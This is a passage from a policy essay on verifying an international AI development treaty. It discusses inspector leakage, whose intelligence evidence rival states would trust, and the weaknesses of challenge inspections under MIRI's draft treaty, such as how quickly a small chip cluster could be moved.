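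Daley suggests two ways to slow the cycle. The first is to design monitoring so that the inspected state can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this works for a whole treaty against a hostile state. The second is for a jointly trusted panel to test possible evasion methods, so that each demand for more access is based on evidence. Scientists from many countries did similar work for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades.

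Coe and Vaynman's theory gives some grounds for optimism. Better remote sensors make access less necessary, and an independent inspectorate could see secrets without passing them to a rival, though UNSCOM shows how this can fail. Panda argues that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* takes the same view of AI. It notes that Russia and the United States never opened their whole arsenals under New START, which expired in February 2026. It suggests that states could likewise test only the riskiest AI models. That could work for models a state admits to having, but it wouldn't find an undeclared site like the mill.

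Political obstacles can also change. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that new leadership or domestic unrest can make rivals more willing to sign, and that rivals who expect deception sometimes risk an agreement if it includes intensive verification.

### Whose evidence other states would believe

The United States, China and Russia have the widest range of ways to collect secret intelligence. Britain, France, Israel and India also have capable intelligence services and their own satellites. Most other countries would depend on allies, a shared inspectorate or commercial satellite images. Governments can restrict access to commercial images, as in March 2025, when Washington temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to images the U.S. government had been providing. An inspectorate could reduce this risk by buying images from companies in several countries.

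The United States would probably face the disclosure dilemma more often than China. Chinese analysts could build much of a case about an American commercial data centre from public permits, company filings and news reports, though not about a secret military cluster. American analysts have fewer such records for China, so they would rely more on evidence from agents and intercepts, which they couldn't show to anyone.

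The United States and China would also each have reasons to reject the other's evidence. An accusation could slow a competitor or force it to open its best data centres, and AI makes documents and photographs easier to fake. China could remind other governments that US claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 were wrong. The United States could refuse to discuss files that Chinese hackers had stolen, because confirming even one detail would help authenticate the rest. Evidence that third countries can check for themselves, such as an image they can order from another satellite company, would be more persuasive than either side's assurances.

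### Challenge inspections under the draft treaty

MIRI's draft treaty calls the parties' own information gathering a key source and assigns a division of the treaty's agency to receive that information and protect secrets. The draft doesn't explain how the agency should test an intelligence agent's report or how much of the report other governments may see.

Any party could ask for a challenge inspection. A council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, would decide by majority vote, with no vetoes. The accused state would then have 24 hours to let inspectors in. During that time officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, unless the council changed the number.

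Twenty-four hours is long enough to move a small cluster. The 320 H100s that could reach the draft's 10^24 FLOP ceiling in 90 days fit into 40 servers, which weigh about five tonnes in total and could be carried by one lorry. The servers for the 32,000 chips in the mill would weigh about 500 tonnes and be much harder to remove unnoticed. Searching vehicles would help, but the searches start only when the agency calls the inspection. By then 15 governments would have discussed it, and a leak could give the accused state several extra days to move the chips.

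The vote is also a problem for secret evidence, because the accuser has to persuade eight governments. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes inspection easier, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, but by 2025 no state had requested one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states tend not to use challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful patron, and propose triggering AI inspections automatically, for example when computing data shows an anomaly, so that no government has to make the accusation.

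Automatic triggers would protect secret sources too, because the official reason for the visit would be a measurement. But they would miss a site that produced no measurable anomaly, and 20 false alarms in one country would use up its yearly allowance.

The agency could also hide inspections prompted by secret tips among inspections made for other reasons. Suppose 15 of the 20 inspections in a country followed public indicators or a random draw, and five followed tips. The mill's owners could then infer little from a visit about whether someone had talked. The electrician would be safer, but inspectors would have to spend much of their time in factories that had broken no rules.
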